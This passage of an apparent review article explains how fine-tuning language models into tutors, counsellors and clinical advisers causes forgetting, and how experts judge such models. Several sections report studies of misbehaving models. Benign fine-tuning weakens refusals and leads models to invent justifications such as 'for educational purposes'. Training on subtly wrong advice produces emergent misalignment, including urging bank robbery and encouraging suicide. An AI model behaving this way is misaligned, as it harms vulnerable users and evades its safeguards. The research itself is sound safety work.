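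There are other reasons for caution. The bound is an upper limit on forgetting, and the actual amount may be far lower. The proof assumes a simpler training method than the one used in the experiments, which rescales the step for each weight. None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters. Three of the four general tests are multiple choice, which is a poor guide to how well a model writes.

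On the fourth test, which measures instruction following, ordinary SFT shortened the average reply from 1,721 characters to 572. Some of the drop in score may therefore come from brevity rather than lost knowledge, as *InstructReplay* found with other tuned models.

#### Choosing the rate for both purposes

The newest evidence, from November 2026, mostly supports Lin and colleagues but includes an important exception. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on chemistry, using software tools, and US bar exam questions. They tried 21 combinations of learning rate and batch size (the number of examples used for each step) and chose the one with the best total of new skill gained and general ability kept.

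The chosen chemistry model gained 34.6 points in chemistry and lost 1.4 on general tests. If the researchers had chosen by the chemistry score alone, as developers often do, the model would have gained another 2.2 points in chemistry and lost another 7.1 on general tests. A 14-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

The exception was the bar exam, the closest of the three tasks to professional advice. The best combination gained 23.3 points on the exam but lost 9.9 in general ability. When the researchers allowed a loss of no more than 3 points, the gain shrank to 7.3, so choosing the rate carefully did not solve the problem.

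A small learning rate is therefore more promising for changing an adviser's habits, which the model can learn quickly, than for adding a body of knowledge. None of these experiments involved training a model as a tutor or counsellor, so this is an inference from other tasks.

### What LoRA protects

In Prashant and colleagues' experiments with Qwen3-4B, LoRA usually protected the parent's abilities only slightly better than ordinary SFT. Developers often expect more protection because LoRA trains so few weights, but changing a small number of weights can still greatly change what the model writes. Training on the invented authors lowered general ability by 7.4 points with LoRA and 9.6 with ordinary SFT, and training on Galician lowered it by 13.4 and 14.3. In chemistry, LoRA lost only 2.1 points, compared with 10.9 for ordinary SFT, but it also learned less chemistry, scoring 51.7% compared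 with 62.5%.

Lin and colleagues found that models trained with LoRA learned very little, averaging 18.1% on medical calculation at the smaller of their two learning rates. This is probably due more to the learning rate than to LoRA itself. Prashant and colleagues used learning rates for LoRA at least 40 times as high as the larger of those two.

Switching off the matrices that LoRA adds restores the original model. This helps with questions about unrelated subjects, but not when a reply needs both the specialist training and the general ability lost during fine-tuning.

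### Mixing in general data

Another remedy is to add examples of general conversation, other languages and arithmetic to the specialist data. Training on these examples pushes the weights back towards values that support the old abilities. Prashant and colleagues describe this as the most effective protection when the original training data are available, but the developers of most open-weight models do not publish their pretraining text. A developer can have a model write substitute examples, but generating and checking them takes work, and they protect only the abilities they cover.

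Liu and colleagues found that mixing general data into legal training can lead a model to give complete reasoning more often without making its answers more accurate. Adding a general dataset to the legal questions raised the share of replies with complete reasoning from 84.9% to 99.0%, but accuracy on the two-option questions was 66.8%, no better than with legal data alone. With equal amounts of general and legal data, accuracy fell to 55.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

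The general examples may need to resemble the requests users will make. For the nutrition adviser, that would mean descriptions in other languages and messages that are not about food, all with the same prompt as the rest of the training data. Such examples would be easy to produce and would require the model to follow the forgotten instructions during training. Tang and colleagues did not test this.

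### Training on the model's own answers

In ordinary SFT, the model learns from text somebody else wrote. Some researchers think this is the main cause of forgetting, because the examples train the model to use wording it would never have produced. They prefer on-policy training, in which the model learns from answers it has just written.

Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) does this with the same expert examples that SFT uses. Applied to the failed midterm, it would work as follows:

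1. The model reads the student's message and writes its own reply.
2. A second copy of the model reads the message together with the tutor's reply. At each point in the first model's reply, it calculates the probabilities of the next token.
3. Training moves the first model's probabilities towards those of the second copy, which itself changes slowly as training continues.

The model learns what it would have written if it had seen the tutor's answer. Joshi and colleagues compared this method with ordinary SFT. For each method, they chose the settings with the highest total of new skill and retained ability. The table gives changes in percentage points.

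| Task | SFT, gain on task | SFT, general loss | SDFT, gain on task | SDFT, general loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Software tools | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

Joshi and colleagues conclude that learning without forgetting does not require on-policy training, since well-tuned SFT did about as well as SDFT, the on-policy method, on two of the three tasks. SDFT still had a clear advantage on the bar exam, where it gained 18.5 points against 7.3 for SFT when a loss of up to 3 points in general ability was allowed. It was also less sensitive to the learning rate and did less damage when the rate was too high.

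SDFT takes more computation because the model has to write a new reply for every example during training, and its settings still need to be chosen carefully. On the bar exam, choosing them by exam score alone would have increased SDFT's gain on the exam by 0.1 points and its loss of general ability by 3.1 points. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes training SDFT at five or six learning rates for each model and dataset, so that a badly chosen rate would not explain its results.

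It takes less compute to have the parent model rewrite the expert answers before training, then use ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The rewritten examples resemble the model's own writing, although they don't change as the model learns. Qwen3.5-4B kept more of its science ability this way in the character-training experiments, but nobody has shown the same for tutoring.

### Reinforcement learning

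Reinforcement fine-tuning is also on-policy, and it mostly strengthens outputs the model could already produce. Tang and colleagues tested 11 models that other developers had trained this way, most of them for maths. The models averaged 42.6% on following instructions, compared with 42.8% for the models they were trained from. Individual changes ranged from a loss of 3.5 points to a gain of 6.5.

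This is much better than the 18.6-point loss for the maths models trained with SFT, but the two groups started from different parent models. The parents of the reinforcement-trained models had already been through SFT on long chains of reasoning, and followed instructions much less well than the other parents did (71.3%). The reinforcement-trained models may therefore have had less of this ability to lose.

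In a direct comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, Joshi and colleagues found that SFT with a lower learning rate and smaller batches matched reinforcement learning on a general-knowledge exam, with almost no loss elsewhere. Reinforcement learning seems to protect general ability, but SFT can sometimes come close with good settings.

The method is expensive because the model writes several answers to each question and, for advice, experts or an LLM judge have to grade them all. Yang and colleagues trained their English tutor this way but did not test it outside teaching.

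### Finding the loss before users do

A developer can't detect forgetting from the training metrics. Joshi and colleagues recorded how far the weights moved and how the training loss fell, and found no noticeable difference between runs with severe forgetting and the other runs. The forgetting began early in training, so stopping sooner would not have prevented it.

Developers have to test general ability directly, but they may need only a few tests and training runs. Joshi and colleagues found that three tests, covering general knowledge, maths and refusal of harmful requests, led to the same choice of settings as their full set of nine. A simple search that began with small batches and adjusted the learning rate after each result needed only 4 of the 21 training runs. It found the best settings for chemistry and tool use and came within 3 points of the best total for the bar exam.

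Multiple-choice tests alone would miss much of the damage. In these experiments, scores on such tests stayed fairly stable, and most of the loss was in tasks where the model had to write something, such as a program or a reply that followed instructions. Advice is also written, and it often draws on several abilities at once. A university could write a few dozen messages like the student's, including some in other languages, some that need arithmetic and some unrelated to courses, and compare the parent model's replies with those from each saved copy of the tuned model.

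## What happens to safe and honest behaviour

One student might tell an AI adviser that she has not slept for a week and sees no way forward, and another might ask for a forged doctor's note to get an extension. A good adviser refers the first student to a counsellor, refuses to help the second, and admits when it does not know a rule. General assistants learn these habits in their assistant training. A developer's tutoring replies may contain no examples of them, so fine-tuning on those replies could unintentionally weaken the habits.

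### Harmless training data and lost refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. They tuned both models for one pass on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. They then sent each model 330 harmful requests and used GPT-4 to score the replies for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of replies that received the worst score.

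| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Adding examples of refusals to the training data helped only partly. After Alpaca training, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was 19.7% with 500 of these examples and 22.1% with 1,000, still about four times the original rate.

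Newer models have the same weakness. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, used only harmless data to make 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. In 84 of these versions, the rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points.

The effect on refusals depended heavily on the training data. In the main experiment, which used LoRA on seven models, training on Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 tuned versions, and training on Dolly did so in 18 of 21. School maths problems weakened them in only three versions, all built on the same parent model, and medical exam questions from MedQA in none. Cao and colleagues did not test tutoring or counselling replies, which probably resemble Alpaca more than exam questions because they answer varied,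 open-ended requests.

Full fine-tuning weakened refusals more than LoRA did. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 0.7% of the harmful requests before tuning, 34% to 59% after LoRA training on collections of general instructions, and 54% to 84% after full fine-tuning on the same collections. Compliance varied by as much as 26 percentage points between training runs that differed only in their random starting conditions, so a developer who retrains an adviser on the same data needs to test its refusals again.

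### Why refusals weaken

Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes. The model might forget its safety training, or training it to be helpful might conflict with training it to avoid harm. Cao and colleagues tested whether the models had lost the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. They trained a simple classifier on each parent model's internal calculations to tell the two kinds of request apart, then applied it unchanged to the tuned versions.

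In all 138 tuned models, including one that complied with 92% of the harmful requests, the classifier separated harmful from harmless requests at the last word of the request about as well as before tuning. The separation weakened at the last formatting token before the reply, where models with weaker refusals kept a median of 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% for the other models. The tuned models still represented which requests were harmful but were less likely to refuse them. The experiment does not establish that the weaker separation causes the lost refusals.

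This pattern fits the example of the tutor's reply, where SFT mostly changed how the model began its response. Refusals also have a typical beginning, such as "I can't". If a collection of training examples contains no refusals, every example trains the model to begin in some other way.

### Medical and reasoning models

When Cao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on maths or MedQA questions, it complied with at most 1.4% of harmful requests. This does not show that medical training is safe, because *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that the same model refused substantially fewer harmful requests after ordinary LoRA training on MedQA. Cao and colleagues trained on only 1,600 examples, so the amount of training may explain the difference.

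Two medical models were less safe than the models they came from in *JMedEthicBench* (2026), which uses Japanese conversations that press for unethical medical help over several turns. Qwen3-8B scored 5.60 for safety, while its medical version, II-Medical-8B, scored 4.50. For the models with 32 billion parameters, the score fell from 6.40 to 4.85. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that UltraMedical had become safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe had become less safe. Medical training can therefore preserve safe behaviour, but developers can't assume that it will.

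Training a model to reason at length may also make it less safe. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three models on about 20,000 maths problems with long worked reasoning. The training also improved the models' performance in other subjects. For example, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on difficult science questions rose from 44.1% to 63.3%. But all three models became much more likely to comply with harmful requests. Safety declined much less when the researchers removed the reasoning from the training data and kept the final solutions.

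The models often produced a justification for not refusing, such as that the request was "for educational purposes". Such justifications appeared in 67% of responses after training with reasoning, 31% after training without it, and 6% before training. Ren and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to keep looking for ways around obstacles, including refusals. The experiment started from pretrained models, so it does not measure how much safety a finished assistant would lose. The result is still a reason to test refusals in advisers such as PsyLLM, which Hu and colleagues trained to write out clinical reasoning before each reply.

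### Emergencies and admitting ignorance

Refusal tests cover only part of what an adviser must do. For example, an adviser should not refuse to talk to a student who sees no way forward, because she has not made a harmful request. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) introduces a test closer to this situation, with 1,100 high-risk medical questions that call for refusal, caution or a referral to safer help. General safety training, medical fine-tuning and external filters each failed on the test in different ways.

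Honesty can also change independently of refusals. The maths training that made the 14-billion-parameter model less safe raised its score on HaluEval, a test of truthfulness, from 54.7% to 72.8%. Tang and colleagues' nutrition advisers became less honest, inventing values for messages that were not about food.

### Wrong advice as training data

A model can also become harmful even if it still refuses harmful requests. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to ordinary questions after they trained it to write insecure code. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for cases where training on a narrow kind of bad answer leads to harmful behaviour on unrelated subjects.

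In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that bad advice has the same effect. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, education and personal finance, and give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They then tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and asked each copy 44 questions, most of them on other subjects.

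Training models on wrong answers from any of the fields caused misalignment, but training them on correct answers did not. A model trained on wrong car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones, which is worrying because a reviewer is less likely to notice subtle errors.

Turner and colleagues reproduced the effect in smaller open-weight models by fine-tuning them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take part in extreme sports. According to Wang and colleagues, a model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, while 99% of its answers were still coherent. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four models on 5,400 examples of subtly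 harmful advice in one field at a time. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers to eight open-ended questions, each asked 30 times.

| Model | Bad medical advice | Bad legal advice | Bad security advice | Correct advice (highest of three fields) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.9% | 23.8% | 27.1% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.7% | 21.3% | 26.7% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5% | 16.7% | 18.8% | 0.4% |
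| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0% | 25.4% | 27.1% | 0.0% |

These percentages do not estimate how often a model would harm ordinary users. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out that these rates depend heavily on the questions, the judge and the cut-off for calling an answer misaligned. But with a much larger set of 3,202 test items, they found almost no misalignment in models trained on correct answers to the same questions. The effect therefore came from the wrong answers rather than from fine-tuning on the subject.

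Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5 14B on risky financial advice and found that it gave harmful answers to harmless questions. Its responses to harmful requests hardly changed, so a test of refusals could miss this problem.

#### Competing explanations

Wang and colleagues think pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, and that training on bad advice strengthens the malicious ones. They found patterns in GPT-4o's internal activity associated with toxic and sarcastic characters. Strengthening one of these patterns made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the tuned models behave better. In open-weight models, Vetter and colleagues found that training on bad advice also weakened patterns linked to refusals, empathetic language and crisis response, all of which a counselling model needs.

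Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that the model takes on an evil character. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, harmful answers were more common on questions that the original model represented as closer to the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and the rate of harmful answers. If they are right, a model trained on bad advice would do the most harm in and around its own field, where people are most likely to use it.

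### How much bad data it takes

Wang and colleagues mixed correct and wrong answers in training sets of 6,000 examples to find out how much wrong data causes the effect. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, while for code it took 75%. The internal pattern linked to toxic characters was already stronger at 5%, when no misalignment showed up in the behavioural test. The researchers warn that 25% is not a safe limit, since deliberate poisoning of training data can work with much less wrong data.

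Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, ran a similar experiment on GPT-4o with advice on finance, health and law. They found noticeable moral misalignment only when more than 75% of the data was wrong, but their conclusion contradicts this by describing a dramatic loss of safety at 10%. Two of the three work for Invisible Technologies, which supplies training data and so has a commercial interest in such warnings.

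Mixing ordinary conversation into the training data can weaken the misalignment caused by training on bad advice. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models trained on equal parts bad advice and general chat. Only one became clearly misaligned, giving harmful answers 18% of the time.

### Repair with correct data

A small amount of correct data can reverse much of the change. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it further on correct code. After about 120 examples, its misalignment score was 0.1%. Training on the same amount of correct health advice instead lowered the score to 0.5%, but that model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on correct code. In a broader test, some harmful behaviours had not fully returned to their original levels.

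Rao and colleagues at first found an even faster recovery, after 40 examples of good financial advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the repaired model became misaligned again when they retrained it on bad advice. A developer who corrects a faulty dataset would do better to retrain from the parent model than to repair the old one with a few good examples.

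### Whether ordinary errors have the same effect

The datasets in these experiments contained wrong answers by design, and in most of them every answer was wrong. A real collection of tutoring replies contains scattered mistakes, such as an old deadline or a misread question. The forum behind GuideLM is not comparable either. More than half of the answers sampled from it were unsuitable, but an answer could be unsuitable just for giving away a correct solution.

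The idea of a malicious character suggests why the difference matters. Suppose that imitating such a character lowers the loss on each wrong answer by a and raises it on each right answer by b. If e is the share of wrong answers, training favours the character only when

e × a > (1 − e) × b

For the answers to favour a malicious character, more than half must be wrong if a equals b, or more than a quarter if a is three times b. But assuming a malicious character doesn't help predict careless errors, such as a tired tutor typing 14 November when the deadline is 4 November. For these errors, a is close to zero, so even many of them would not favour the character. This is a simplification, but it distinguishes careless errors from consistently harmful advice.

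The available evidence is mostly consistent. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on human-written data with natural faults, including wrong maths solutions and insecure code from real projects. Some of the resulting models gave misaligned answers, but those models had also become incoherent. In the models that stayed coherent, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned. Training on faulty data gave only slightly and inconsistently worse results than training on good data, and the pattern linked to toxic characters was barely active. However, the faulty data did not include professional advice, and the researchers don't rule out that more clearly malicious human writing could cause misalignment.

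Vetter and colleagues also failed to produce coherent misalignment by training on human-written web pages, even ones about villains and domination. Training on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same pages produced misaligned answers up to about 10% of the time. This matters for counselling models, which often learn from conversations that other models wrote. A model with a faulty prompt might leave out the same referral in thousands of conversations, whereas a human tutor's mistakes vary from day to day. Nobody seems to have tested whether an omission like that spreads to other subjects.

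Errors in an ordinary dataset are therefore more likely to make an adviser inaccurate than malicious. The choice of parent model still matters. Wang and colleagues also tuned a version of GPT-4o that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Before tuning, it gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, and about half of these encouraged suicide in reply to someone asking for help with a personal problem. Tuning it on harmless human-written data made misaligned answers up to three times as common.

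### Checking the data before training

Providers screen customers' training data, but their filters can miss harmful examples. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, mixed harmless examples with ones known to cause misalignment, and OpenAI's fine-tuning filter missed some of the harmful ones. When asked directly which datasets would cause harm, two strong general models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, were right about half the time, roughly what guessing would achieve.

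A system that combined a model's analysis of the data with results from earlier training runs was right 69.7% of the time. Removing the examples it flagged from UltraChat, an ordinary chat dataset, usually improved answers to multiple-choice questions about behaviour. The benefit was unclear in open-ended conversations, which are closer to professional advice.

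## What expert judgement can and cannot show

There is no answer key for whether the student with the failed midterm should drop statistics, so researchers usually ask experienced practitioners to judge whether a tuned model advises her better than the original model. Much of the evidence for specialist training, including PsyLLM's lead over GPT-4o, comes from such judgements. But they need careful interpretation, because the academics in the GuideLM study most often gave first place to a tutor they had also found less accurate.

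### Ways to use experts

With a rating scale, an expert reads one reply and gives it a score, for example from 1 to 5 for empathy. Scores are easy to average, but experts may use the scale differently, so a 3 from one may mean the same as a 4 from another.

A checklist reduces this problem by specifying in advance what counts. HealthBench, a collection of health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025, works this way. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation and assigned points to each criterion, and a language model checks which ones an answer meets. A checklist for the student's question might include asking about the drop deadline. A reply gets no credit for a useful point that isn't on the list.

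In a blind comparison, an expert reads two replies without knowing which model wrote them and chooses the better one. Because the same expert judges both, a strict expert is equally strict with each. The choice doesn't show whether either reply is good enough to send. For example, a tutor can prefer the kinder of two replies when both give the wrong deadline.

Researchers can also follow the people who received the advice and measure whether they passed the course or became less depressed. These outcome studies don't depend on an expert's prediction of what will help, but they take much longer and cost much more.

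### How far experts agree

When experts disagree about the same replies, a study's result depends partly on which experts the researchers hired. A high percentage of matching verdicts can hide this disagreement. Suppose two counsellors each judge whether 100 replies are safe, and each marks five as unsafe, with no overlap. Their verdicts match on 90 replies, but they disagree about every reply that either of them marked unsafe.

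| | Counsellor B: safe | Counsellor B: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Counsellor A: safe | 84 | 6 |
| Counsellor A: unsafe | 6 | 4 |

They agree on 88 replies. But each calls 90% of the replies safe, so two people handing out labels at random in those proportions would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the raters filled:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.33

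A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The low kappa here reflects a real problem, because the counsellors agreed on only four of the 16 replies that at least one of them thought unsafe. If each had called half the replies safe, the same 88% agreement would give a kappa of 0.76.

When raters score replies on a scale, researchers often measure their agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the replies. The rest comes from differences between raters and from error.

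Experts agree more on some questions than on others. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated emotional support from language models. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.80 on how much a reply soothed the user, 0.69 on how much it offered a new way of seeing the problem, and 0.40 on how much it endorsed the user's view. Narrow questions also help experts agree. *VERA-MH* (2026) describes a safety checklist for mental health chatbots. The checklist's developers narrowed its questions and arranged them as a flow chart, and practising clinicians who used it reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77.

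#### Three psychiatrists

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) found far less agreement between experts on broader questions. Three psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes, then scored 360 replies to invented mental health messages on eight five-point scales. The replies came from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. Agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), ranged from 0.09 for whether a reply made the limits of an AI clear to 0.30 for active listening. All eight values were below 0.40, which is usually considered poor reliability.

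Part of the low agreement may come from the replies themselves. If the four models wrote replies of similar quality, the psychiatrists had few real differences to agree on, as in the example with the two counsellors. But interviews afterwards showed that the psychiatrists also had different priorities. One focused mainly on whether a reply could hurt someone, another on whether the person would go on to seek help, and a third on the user's culture and circumstances.

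The third psychiatrist gave a high score for clear limits only when the reply stated that it came from an AI and not a professional. Few replies did, so the third psychiatrist gave 92% of them a 2. The first psychiatrist was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. The third psychiatrist gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that the first scored 4, and the average of 3 for those replies reflects neither psychiatrist's standard.

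Experts disagreed widely about replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and least about replies on ADHD. According to the abstract, suicide and self-harm was the most divisive category, but in the detailed results disagreement was very slightly higher for replies that might reinforce hallucinations. The disagreement over suicidal thoughts is important because students who have them are those for whom an adviser's reply matters most.

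#### What averaging can fix

Researchers usually deal with disagreement by averaging more raters. If r is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of the average of k raters is

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For the psychiatrists' scores taken together, r was 0.27, which gives 0.53 for the average of three. Nine similar raters would reach about 0.77.

A larger panel gives a steadier average, but its make-up still matters. If one psychiatrist is stricter than another, the strictness affects a tuned model and its parent equally and cancels out of the comparison, but a difference in values does not. Suppose fine-tuning makes a counselling model warmer and removes its reminders that it is an AI. A psychiatrist who puts warmth first might prefer the tuned model, while one who puts the reminders first might prefer its parent. The result would then depend on how many of each the researchers recruited.

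### Two comparisons of clinical tools with opposite results

OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI are specialised tools that answer doctors' clinical questions. In June 2026, researchers at NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin published a comparison of both tools with three general models in *Nature Medicine*. An earlier version, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), used only benchmark questions. Peer reviewers objected that general models might have seen the answers in training, so the researchers added 100 questions from doctors at NYU Langone and had physicians judge the responses, as Spichak (2026) recounts in *Generalist Versus Specialist*.

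Three physicians from a group of 12 scored each answer from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written it. The six systems received 1,800 ratings in total. In *Medicine*, an article for the German technology site heise online, Dennstädt reports average scores of 3.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3.54 for GPT-5.2 and 3.52 for Claude Opus 4.6. OpenEvidence (3.24) and UpToDate (3.17) scored slightly below the AI summaries in ordinary Google searches (3.27).

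Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) found the reverse in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. When physicians compared pairs of answers, OpenEvidence came first for accuracy, usefulness, sourcing, ease of verification and completeness.

| | *Nature Medicine* study | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the doctors' questions | NYU Langone's own GPT system | OpenEvidence |
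| Number of questions | 100 | 620 |
| Physicians | 12 | 149, matched by specialty |
| Judgements | 1,800 scores | 1,156 comparisons |
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Specialised tools | OpenEvidence, UpToDate Expert AI | OpenEvidence |
| Rated higher | General models | OpenEvidence |

Feng and colleagues' main measure is the share of comparisons a system won minus the share it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored 24.7 points, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored close to zero, and GPT-5.5 scored −21.1. Many comparisons were ties. Against GPT-5.5, OpenEvidence won 45.0% of comparisons on accuracy and lost 14.7%, and physicians called the answers about equal in the other 40%. When the researchers counted only answers that a physician called "much better", OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy shrank to 9.6 points.

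#### Where the questions came from

In each study, the real questions came from users of one side's product, and that side won. Doctors may ask a general chatbot different kinds of questions than they ask a medical reference tool, and OpenEvidence's developers have built their product around the questions its users ask.

Both studies also used questions from HealthBench, which allows a partial check. In the *Nature Medicine* study, GPT-5.2 scored 88.0 out of 100 on HealthBench and OpenEvidence scored 62.6. When Feng and colleagues had physicians compare answers to 187 HealthBench questions, OpenEvidence led on accuracy by 14.1 points. This was smaller than its lead on its own users' questions, which fits the idea that those questions gave it an advantage, although the margins of error overlap. But the source of the questions can't fully explain the conflicting results, because the two studies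 had different winners even on HealthBench.

Newer general models can't explain the difference between the two studies' results either, because Gemini 3.1 Pro was tested in both and did better than OpenEvidence in one and worse in the other. OpenEvidence may have changed between the studies, since Feng and colleagues used the version available on 15 June 2026, three days after the *Nature Medicine* study appeared.

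#### Who judged the answers, and how

Feng and colleagues matched questions to raters by specialty, giving cardiology questions to cardiologists, for example. The other study is not known to have done this. A specialist is more likely to notice an outdated treatment, but many of the doctors who ask these questions are not specialists in the subject. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language summary of a study in *JAMA*, reports that 35% to 88% of questions to the tool, depending on the specialty, fell outside the doctor's own field. Feng and colleagues accept that matching by specialty improves judgements of accuracy but may make judgements of usefulness less reliable.

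Asking physicians to choose between two answers instead of scoring each one should not by itself reverse a result, because a physician would normally choose the answer they would score higher. The difference in criteria may matter more. Physicians scored clarity only in the *Nature Medicine* study, and they found some of OpenEvidence's answers hard to follow. Only Feng and colleagues asked about sources, where OpenEvidence had its largest lead, 38.8 points. None of the physicians behind that figure saw citations, so they must have judged the sources from the wording of the answers. But both studies covered completeness, and their results directly conflict. Physicians in the *Nature Medicine* study often noted missing clinical content in OpenEvidence's answers, while those in Feng and colleagues' study put it 30.9 points ahead.

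Feng and colleagues report that physicians who saw the same pair agreed 74% to 77% of the time. They counted two ratings as agreeing if they were at most one step apart on a five-step scale, and random ratings would agree by that standard 52% of the time. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was low, at 0.23 to 0.38 on four criteria and 0.09 for ease of verification. A single physician's choice is therefore weak evidence, although an average over hundreds of comparisons can still be fairly precise.

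Physicians took a median of 127 seconds per comparison to read two answers and make five judgements, which left little time to look up a dose or a guideline. Their accuracy ratings probably reflect what they already knew and how convincing they found each answer.

#### Length and prompts

Longer answers tended to win, and GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons, which may explain much of its poor results. The table gives each system's accuracy figure when its answer was longer and when it was shorter.

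| System | Longer answer | Shorter answer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +35.9 | +17.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +7.1 | −20.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +6.1 | −25.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | +2.1 | −23.2 |

Answer length, or something correlated with it such as the amount of clinical detail, clearly affected the margins. But OpenEvidence won more often than it lost even when its answer was the shorter one, so length doesn't account for its first place.

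The general models could search the web, but the researchers gave them little instruction on how to answer a clinician. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that prompts written for each model might have improved the answers. OpenEvidence's developers had presumably already done this for their product. The comparison is fair for a hospital that would use OpenEvidence or a general model without changes, but it is less informative for a hospital willing to write its own prompts.

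#### Who ran the survey

OpenEvidence helped plan the data collection, sent out the survey and paid the physicians who took part. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and 149 (1.2%) completed the evaluation. None of the researchers is affiliated with the company. They fixed the statistical analysis in advance, carried it out without knowing which system was which, and have published the questions, answers and ratings.

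Physicians who responded to OpenEvidence's email may already have thought well of the company, but the answers were shown without names, so they could favour OpenEvidence only by recognising its style. Its accuracy lead was 33.8 points among physicians with an OpenEvidence account and 22.6 points among those without one. Familiarity may therefore have increased the lead, but physicians without an account also preferred its answers.

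The *Nature Medicine* study has faced accusations of bias too. According to Spichak, OpenEvidence called for its retraction and claimed the researchers had asked for access to its system to help build a competing product. The researchers stand by the study and say they disclosed their interests properly. UpToDate objected that outsiders can't reproduce the results because the researchers released only a sample of the 100 questions.

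The question source, the criteria and the version of OpenEvidence could each have contributed to the reversal, and only a new study that varied them one at a time could separate their effects. Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reported in September that the company had since released three new models for clinicians, and that another of its models had scored 100% on MedQA. In the *Nature Medicine* study, OpenEvidence had scored 89.6%.

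#### Why neither study tests fine-tuning

Both studies compared whole products. The companies behind the clinical tools don't disclose their base models or how they trained them, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. OpenEvidence could have led in one study because of medical training, better retrieval, licensed journals or instructions about how to write for doctors. It could have trailed in the other because its base model was weaker, even if medical training had improved that model.

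Vu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Roleplaying with Structure*, made the comparison that both studies lack. They tuned Llama 3 8B on therapy conversations that larger models had written from real patients' questionnaire results. In blind comparisons, therapists preferred the tuned model's replies to those of the original model. But the tuned model scored lower on questions from mock exams for counsellors (0.49 against 0.54, and 0.58 against 0.62 when the models reasoned step by step). A study that used only one of these measures would have missed either the improvement or the loss.

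### Language models as judges

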